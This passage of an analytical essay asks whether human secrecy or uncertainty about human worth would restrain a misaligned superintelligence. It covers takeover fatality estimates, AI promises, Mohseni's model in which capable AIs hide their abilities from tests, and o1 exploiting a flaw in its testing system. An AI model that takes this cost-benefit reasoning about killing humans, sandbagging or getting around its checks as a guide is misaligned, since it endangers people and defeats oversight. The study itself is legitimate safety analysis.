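| Material for a habitat | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sunlight for the Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 2,200 |

The owner of the chest needed a p of 15%. Turchin would raise V from a millionth to 1%, because he thinks it "safe to say" that humans are worth that share of everything an AI could have. This would lower the first threshold to one in a billion, but his 1% looks like a guess.

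A small D also gives the AI less reason to investigate. If it already meant to spare humans, it would spend at most (1 − p)D to find out whether they were worth their habitat, as with the locksmith. That is no more than one part in 100 billion of its resources. Turchin makes a similar point about computing power. To settle all the questions he raises, the AI might have to model other AIs and much of the universe, which could use more computation than human atoms would provide. It might do better to let people live and leave the questions for later. But this protects humans only while finding the answer takes a lot of resources. If the AI worked it out during other research, it would have no resources to save by staying ignorant, and even a tiny D would be worth collecting.

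The estimate for the habitat also assumes that humans leave Earth. Earth makes up half of the easily available solid matter in the inner Solar System, and Turchin admits that preserving the whole planet would set back an AI in a hurry to build more than any other option. He still recommends it, partly because Earth's gravity makes it awkward to mine and partly because it may hold unique information.

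His other figures are less comforting. A base of a few thousand tons could support a small group of people, while a few milligrams of advanced computer memory could store the information about humanity. An AI that wants only the information could keep it with far fewer resources than a habitat would need. A reply to *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* accepts that some of the letter's arguments are reasons to keep some humans, but far fewer than are alive now.

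Sparing humans also means giving up more at the start. Their bodies are a convenient source of carbon for an AI that hasn't yet left the Earth, and they may try to switch it off. Turchin estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for a young AI than going without human atoms, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would matter as much as the atoms. But he argues that a young AI still needs people to keep the power stations running, and that once it has its own infrastructure, their weapons can't reach it. Killing them would therefore be either suicidal or pointless. This argument holds only if there is no period in between when the AI can manage without people but they can still hurt it. Turchin thinks such a period probably wouldn't occur, and would be very short if it did.

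### Hiding things on purpose

None of the arguments so far requires humans to hide anything. They rely mostly on what the AI doesn't yet know about the future, and their writers publish them in the hope that it will read them. The 2023 letter even offers to go on producing training data and to build machines that would look for ways humans could be valuable, which is closer to disclosure than to concealment. Deliberate concealment needs a separate argument.

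Humans may have a reason to hide their worth, because sparing them would use few of a superintelligence's resources. If a one-in-100,000 chance that humans are valuable is enough for the AI to spare them, it may well believe the chance is that high already. It would then spare them unless it learned that they were worthless, so they could gain by making this harder to learn, as the owners of empty chests did at p = 0.20. For people who are confident of humanity's worth, concealment would protect against the possibility that they are wrong or that the AI misjudges what it sees.

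Concealment could also backfire by making the AI suspect that people were hiding a weapon. And if the AI currently thought people were not worth keeping, it would spare them only because it expected to learn more, and concealment could remove that reason.

How well concealment would work depends on what people hid.

| What humans might keep opaque | Who would hold it | How the AI would know it exists | Does its value need living humans? |
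|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of living brains | Everyone, in different shares | It knows that people remember and can do things they have never recorded | Only until it can scan or preserve brains |
| Future discoveries and culture | Nobody yet | It can judge from what people have produced before | Yes, unless running copies of people could produce them |
| Deliberately kept secrets | Individuals or small groups | It has their word, and perhaps a sample | Only until it gets the secret out of them |

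People would not need to persuade an AI that their brains contain information. Each person holds a different share of it, so nobody could hand over the whole, and people could hide more by writing less down and refusing scans. But Turchin advises an AI that is determined to kill humanity to freeze or scan people's brains first, so that it can rebuild the people later if it wants them. An AI that took this advice could keep the information without keeping anyone alive. If people turned out to be much alike, it might also infer what the other brains contain from a few scans.

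Humans can't conceal future discoveries and culture, because these don't exist yet. The AI's uncertainty about them isn't strategic, since nobody could resolve it. It may still be the best protection of the three, because the AI can't steal work that nobody has done. Humans could add some opacity by releasing new work slowly and hiding how much was left, which was the best course for the man with the recipes. But he had only himself to control, while this plan would need millions of scientists and artists to cooperate, and any of them could gain by publishing first.

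Deliberate secrets fit the definition of strategic opacity best, and Turchin claims to have one. Near the end of his message, he tells the AI that he knows a further reason, never published, that would increase what most unaligned AIs stand to gain. He is right to disclose that the secret exists while hiding what it is. He would reveal it in parts, as Scheherazade did with her stories, and only if he were alive in a world that a benevolent AI had made. To learn it, the AI would have to "scan my brain, run my emulation and ask me".

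The AI has only Turchin's word for this, though. Billions of people could just as easily make the same claim, and he offers no sample. He also asserts that at least one of several other statements is true, including that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation and that he can work miracles. He explains that he is making such claims first so that nobody else can use them to manipulate a future AI for selfish ends. This explanation would give an AI good reason to discount the secret too. Even if the AI believed him, it would need to save only him. It could scan him, which he would count as a kind of survival, ask its question and still use everyone else's atoms.

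## The case that human secrets would not restrain a superintelligence

Turchin's secret would protect him only while it was hard for an AI to extract. Critics of the argument from uncertainty doubt that it would stay hard for long. Some add that the AI could copy what people know, or that nothing people know would be worth as much to it as the space they occupy.

### Inspection gets cheaper

At p = 0.3, the neighbour looks inside the chest only if the locksmith charges less than 10.5. If the charge falls from 12 to 5, the owner's chance of survival drops from 100% to 30%, although nothing about him or his chest has changed. A superintelligence would probably face the equivalent of a lower charge, because it could read faster than people, predict them better and scan what they refused to tell it. The commenter who answered the 2023 appeal in the voice of an AI had this in mind, imagining an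 AI whose top priority was to work out its best strategy. That AI expected to finish, so its uncertainty about humans wouldn't last.

A defender of concealment can point out that people are also safer if inspection is expected to get easier. At p = 0.1, with the locksmith charging 12, the neighbour would burn the house today and gain 15. If she expects the charge to fall to 5 by next year, she can pay a year's rent of 1, look then, and get 23.5 − 5 − 1 = 17.5 on average, so she waits. Similarly, an AI that expects to understand people easily in a few years has a reason not to destroy them before then. But the owner gains only a year and then a 10% chance of survival.

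Nobody knows how quickly inspection would become easier, but recent mathematics suggests that the change could be sudden and uneven. In *Open No More*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes the night in October when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. He reckons that theoretical computer science advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. Yet the AI had solved under 10% of the problems that OpenAI gave it, and people who rely on a problem being hard can't easily tell in advance whether AI will solve it. In 2022, Fortnow thought that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in his papers. He admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine it would be finding the proofs within five years.

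### What encryption could protect

People might try to keep inspection difficult with encryption, which scrambles a message so that nobody can read it without a key. Most ciphers in everyday use are secure only if certain mathematical problems take too long to solve, and nobody has proved that they do.

Assumptions about how hard a problem is can turn out to be false. The problem 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any method must take at least 2^(kn) steps, for some fixed k above zero. For 27 years, researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)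 explains how OpenAI's AI disproved it in October 2026, with an algorithm whose exponent grows roughly as n log log n/√(log n), more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

The refutation doesn't by itself break any practical cipher. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm only tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods engineers already use. He also notes that nobody has settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving all such problems would break most codes. He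 thinks AI is so far providing the benefits of such a method "without losing cryptography".

This is less reassuring for someone who wants to hide a secret from a superintelligence for centuries than for someone who wants to protect a bank transfer. The AI can store the encrypted message in almost no space and wait for a better algorithm, without having to keep the person who wrote it alive.

A one-time pad avoids the problem because its security doesn't depend on any computation being hard. The key is a string of random letters as long as the message, and the sender uses it only once. The same eight scrambled letters could decrypt to "treasure" with one key and "emptybox" with another. Since every key is equally likely, no amount of computing can show which is right.

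But the AI could look for the key, or for somebody who remembers the message. If the owner destroys the key and forgets the message, nobody can ever read it, so the neighbour has no reason to wait. The scrambled text also looks exactly like random letters, so anybody can produce a convincing fake with no effort. The neighbour tolerates at most 5.7 fake boxes for each real one, and there would soon be far more than that. So although a pad hides a message very well, it can't show that the message is worth reading.

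### An AI that would rather not know

This argument assumes that the AI would seek out what humans hide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives several reasons why it might not. Good's theorem about free information covers only agents that maximise their average payoff and are certain to update by Bayes' rule. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. Others let an agent hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and an agent that dislikes such ambiguity may also avoid information.

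Even an AI that does maximise its average payoff may doubt its own updating. Exact updating by Bayes' rule takes too much computation in many realistic problems, and an AI is a physical system that can go wrong. Neth argues that an agent that assigns any chance to updating badly should turn down free information in some situations.

In an extreme case, the owner's neighbour judges each choice only by its worst possible result. Burning the house brings her 15 for certain. If she waits a year, she may find an empty chest and end up with 14, so she burns the house today, whatever p is. A less extreme neighbour who distrusts what she would learn might help the owner at p = 0.3, because she would spare him without opening the chest. The owner at p = 0.1 would lose his year either way. The case for concealment relies on a curious AI mainly where the AI would otherwise destroy people.

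Neth mainly criticizes a proposal for keeping AI under human control. In the Off-Switch Game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an AI tries to do what people want but isn't sure what that is. It therefore has a reason to ask them first and to let them switch it off. Suppose an assistant called Rob might book a hotel for Alice, and believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 because Alice will refuse if the value is below zero.

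The advantage of asking is so small that slightly unreliable answers remove it. If Alice's reply has more than about a 1.2% chance of misrepresenting what she wants, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth points out that people sometimes mislead others about their preferences, including for strategic reasons. The stakes could be much higher than in a hotel booking, for example if an AI were considering a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

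Defenders of concealment rarely consider that people who disguise what they value, in case a hostile AI is listening, also give a well-meaning AI a reason to stop consulting them. Staying silent does less damage because it doesn't mislead the AI. But an AI that knows people are keeping secrets from it may find it harder to tell when they are being candid.

### Copies instead of people

If the AI wants what people know, it may be able to keep that knowledge without sparing the people. Suppose the neighbour can copy the contents of the chest, along with the owner's skill in using them, and the copy preserves 60% of their value. At p = 0.3, sparing him is worth 30 to her. Copying everything and then burning the house is worth 15 + 0.6 × 30 = 33, so she does that if copying costs less than 3.

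More generally, let s be the share of the value that survives in the copy and k the cost of making it. If she has to choose today, and the copy is worth making, she spares him only if

(1 − s) × pV is at least D − k.

Copying also undermines the argument for delay, which assumed she couldn't undo the fire. At p = 0.1, waiting a year to learn the truth brought her 22.5. With a perfect copy, she gets the 15 from the ground and keeps a chest worth 10 on average, which makes 25 minus the cost of copying. If copying costs less than 2.5, she burns the house today, even without knowing what she has copied.

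A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight imagines a distant successor to today's GPT models telling humanity that simulations would be far better for its research than a preserved Earth. It says it could run them on a tiny part of the Sun's output and reset the simulated people to the period when they were most interesting, such as 1999, before AI had influenced them.

Some people would regard a running copy of themselves as survival, and others would consider it worse than death. A copy that the AI stores and never runs is harder to call survival. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, counts a person stored this way as dead. A commenter on those notes argues that stored minds would still suit the AI better than living people, because it could trade them to a wider range of buyers, such as curious aliens, and could rebuild the solar system later if a buyer wanted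 the original setting.

Greenblatt replies that the AI would gain very little by copying everyone instead of keeping them alive. On his account, the main drawback of keeping people alive is the delay while the AI gathers them into shelters, before its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable. Scanning them all first would involve a similar delay. In the chest example, this means k is nearly as large as D. If copying cost 14 and preserved 90% of the value, then at p = 0.3, copying and burning would bring the neighbour 15 + 27 − 14 = 28, which is less than the 30 she expects from sparing him, so she would spare him.

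This answer is good for an AI that wants every mind on Earth, but poor for one that would be satisfied with a few thousand scans and the contents of the world's libraries, because k is then small and s may still be high.

Doubt about whether the copy is complete gives people some further protection. Once the original is gone, the AI can't check what the copy left out, so it has a reason to keep people until it has tested the copy against them. But this protection lasts only as long as the copy keeps failing the tests, and an AI that is good at understanding minds is likely to be good at copying them.

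### Humans may be worth less than their sunlight

Even if the AI can't make an adequate copy, people would still be in danger if V were smaller than D. An AI would give up very little by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight, but Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that people could persuade it to do so through trade. He compares such a trade to getting $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. The sale would work only if Arnault wanted the cookie, valued it at more than $77, and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

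Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect trade between unequal partners. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and one of them makes both faster. If each specialises a little and they trade, the faster country gets the same food for 25 hours of work instead of 26, and the slower one for 45 instead of 50. But this arithmetic assumes that the workers and their land exist whatever happens. It doesn't show that the slower country's people produce more than someone else could on the same land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them.

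So a small D doesn't protect anyone by itself. If the most that people could make with $77 of sunlight were worth $60 to the AI, no value of p would save them. Secrecy wouldn't help either, because the AI might not need to know what people had. It could estimate what it could do with the same energy and conclude that no arrangement of eight billion human brains was likely to do better.

The best reply is that this limit applies only to things the AI could make for itself. No amount of energy will recreate a conversation that left no record, so the AI could learn what was said only from someone who remembers it. Whether it would give up sunlight for such memories depends on what it wants, and an indifferent AI seems unlikely to want most people's memories enough to do so.

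Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the AI always having a use for more energy. He expects this because companies train AI to solve harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a piece of software that failed to start. The model found a mistake in the testing system, started the software itself and made it output the answer. If a company did build an AI that had no use for more than a few gigawatts, Yudkowsky writes, it or a competitor would then build a more profitable one. The AI with limited energy needs would gain little from taking people's sunlight, so even slight uncertainty about their worth might be enough to restrain it.

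### Promises that a young AI makes

An AI that did want something from people could offer to protect them in return. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a young AI that people can still switch off, which offers them a share of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares advise people to refuse. Humans evolved a sense of honour because a good reputation helped them in small groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly, and AI training is unlikely to produce the same feeling. Once the AI is strong, nobody can punish it for breaking its promise, so the commitment problem returns.

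Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might be able to bind itself, but they argue that people couldn't tell whether it had. The young AI might be lying, or it might be sincere but wrong about what it would become. With some caution, they compare the later AI to an adult deciding whether to honour a promise made at the age of four.

They also compare the AI to a used-car dealer. The dealer wants $8,000 for a car that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. But if the dealer can see that this buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one, he will bring out a broken one.

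Parties that can read each other's minds are an exception. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied programs that could inspect each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their programmers used different languages. Two superintelligences might make deals like this, but people can't read an AI well enough to do the same. Human secrecy would make such deals even harder, because the AI would also need to read the people.

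This objection weakens the case for openness more than the case for concealment, because an owner who can't trust his neighbour's promise has no reason to hand over his recipe. He can rely only on arrangements that need no promise, such as making new pots every year.

### Secretive people may look dangerous

An AI that doesn't know what people are hiding has to consider that it might be dangerous as well as valuable. This leaves much less room for error than there was with the chest. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans are worth a millionth of all its resources. The expected value of keeping them is then a billionth of its resources. Turchin's habitat would take only a hundredth of that, so keeping them would still be worthwhile. But the AI could lose everything if humans switched it off, and a chance of about one in a billion that they would succeed is enough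 to cancel the benefit of keeping them.

Several people who responded to Greenblatt's notes expect an AI to kill for this reason. One of them writes that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a rival AI, and that a deadly virus would make the rest of its plan simpler. Greenblatt replies that early mass killing might provoke a stronger response, while an AI that gathered power slowly might never need to kill on that scale. He adds that human coups usually kill few people. His critics answer that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI might not.

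People could try to reduce the danger by being open about weapons and AI projects and keeping everything else private. This would be difficult in practice, because the AI couldn't tell whether an encrypted message contained a poem or plans for a rival AI. The danger would also fall if the AI became so strong that people couldn't hurt it, but by then it would probably be able to uncover their secrets.

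### Mohseni's model of need and fear

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) combines what an AI needs from people and what it fears from them in one bargaining model. The AI and humans divide one unit of resources. The AI reaches its full output only if humans get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of that output. At θ = 0 it depends on humans completely, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

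If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI. They might lose it in a war, or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The AI loses γ, which Mohseni measures as a fraction of the most it could produce.

Mohseni asks when humans can be better off than they were before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about them. Let x be the share of resources that would leave them just as well off as before. An AI with nothing to fear will give up at most what humans add to its output, so x must be less than 1 − θ. If humans can also hurt the AI, the limit rises to 1 − θ + γ. (In the first case, the limit must also exceed the share that keeps human labour and institutions going.)

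Suppose humans need a third of all resources. If they can't hurt the AI, they can stay better off only while the AI would produce less than two thirds of its full output without them. If the AI doesn't need them at all, they must be able to destroy more than a third of what it could produce.

The AI's capability doesn't appear in these conditions, but it matters indirectly because a more capable AI probably needs humans less, and any given damage is a smaller share of its output. Mohseni assumes both trends without deriving them. If people keep finding new tasks that an AI can't do without them, their leverage could last.

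Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. The more they would lose if bargaining failed, the worse the terms they must accept. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give them only what they would have without a deal, or just enough to keep them working if that is more. On one path that Mohseni calculates, humans fall below their pre-AI position when the AI alone could still produce only about a third of its full output.

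Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A secret known to ten thousand people would therefore gain them nothing, however much the AI wanted it, unless they all held out together.

### Adding doubt about what humans are worth

In Mohseni's model, the AI knows how much humans contribute. To see whether doubt would change the result, suppose the AI assigns probability r to humans accounting for 60% of its output (θ = 0.4) and probability 1 − r to their contributing nothing (θ = 1). As before, humans need a third of the resources to be as well off as they were.

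If the AI gives them that third, it keeps two thirds of its full output whichever is true. If it gives them nothing, it gets 1 − 0.6r on average. It therefore prefers to support them if r is above about 56%.

As with the chest, doubt can change the result. Humans who contribute nothing can keep their old standard of living if the AI thinks they probably matter. Humans who account for 60% of its output lose that standard if the AI puts r at 50%, so they would gain by proving what they do. The main difference is that the threshold is 56% instead of 15%, because a third of all resources is a lot to give up.

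The AI could also deal with its doubt in ways that use fewer resources. It could cut people's share for a year and see whether its own output fell, as long as human institutions would recover. Or it could keep a small group of people in case they proved useful later. If humans had a thousandth of the resources, their payoff in this example would be about 0.003, compared with 0.63 before AI. Some people might survive on that, but it isn't the good relationship Mohseni is asking about. Uncertainty about human worth seems to give an AI much more reason to keep a few people than to treat humanity well.

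### The AI can hide things too

Mohseni does include secrets in one part of the model, but the AI is the one keeping them. At this stage humans are the stronger party, because they can still halt the AI. They test how capable it is, and would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, since it might be misaligned.

Suppose humans gain 10 by letting a weak AI continue. If they let a highly capable one continue, they are equally likely to gain 10 or lose 40, for an average loss of 15. One AI in five is highly capable and can pretend to be weak, and tests catch one pretender in five. Humans let every AI that looks weak continue, because they still gain on average by doing so. Capable AIs then pretend to be weak if pretending loses them less than 80% of what they gain by continuing.

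| | Average human gain per AI |
|---|---|
| Every capable AI shows its ability and humans halt it | 8 |
| Every capable AI pretends to be weak | 5.6 |

Mohseni proves that, under conditions like these, every capable AI hides its ability in any equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. Even well-meaning AIs hide, because humans would halt them too, so hiding is no evidence of bad intentions. The result requires capable AIs to be fairly rare. In this example, if they made up more than about 45% of all AIs, humans would no longer trust an AI that looked weak.

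This is the same pooling as in the oilcloth example, with humans in the neighbour's place. It makes timing difficult for people who want to bargain with their secrets, because they have the most to bargain with before the AI becomes the stronger party, and the AI has a reason to hide how close that is. Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt an AI shouldn't depend only on its capability, since that would reward the AI for hiding what it can do. Mohseni also recommends building any device that will bind the AI to its promises while humans can still halt it, because later the AI might outthink whoever enforces the deal.

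### How many people might survive

Mohseni's conclusion is about whether humans end up better off and does not address how many would survive. Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He breaks these estimates down by cause and calls them speculative.

| Cause | Chance that many or most people die | Chance of extinction |
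|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry destroys the conditions people need | 25% | 15% |
| The AIs want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| Killing people helps the AIs take or keep power | No single figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for taking and keeping power apply only if industry hasn't already caused extinction. In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimates of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, to perhaps 35%, and of the chance that it would cause something close to extinction, to perhaps 25%.

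He expects many people to survive, mainly because keeping them alive would take so little time and so few resources. Moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. He thinks it is about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to do this. Some might care a little about people for their own sake. Others might expect a reward from aliens who cared about people, or from distant agents whose choices they could predict but whom they could never meet.

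A slight motive might still not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered to them, they might be racing each other, or they might never get round to such a low priority. Allowing for these possibilities, Greenblatt estimates a chance of around 70% that a slight motive exists and is enough.

One critic objects that an agent that cares slightly about something won't necessarily devote a small share of its resources to it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Greenblatt answers that he means caring enough to give up the resources actually required, and points out that people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. That may describe kindness fairly, but an AI that keeps people only because they might be useful would compare keeping them with everything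 else it could do with the same resources, as the shopper does.

None of the motives Greenblatt relies on depends on what people know or hide. He expects that if the AIs had no reason to care about people and nobody offered them a reward, everyone would die, most likely as a side effect of industry. Human secrets would change that outcome only if the AIs thought them worth a month's delay and couldn't get them sooner by scanning a few of the people who held them.
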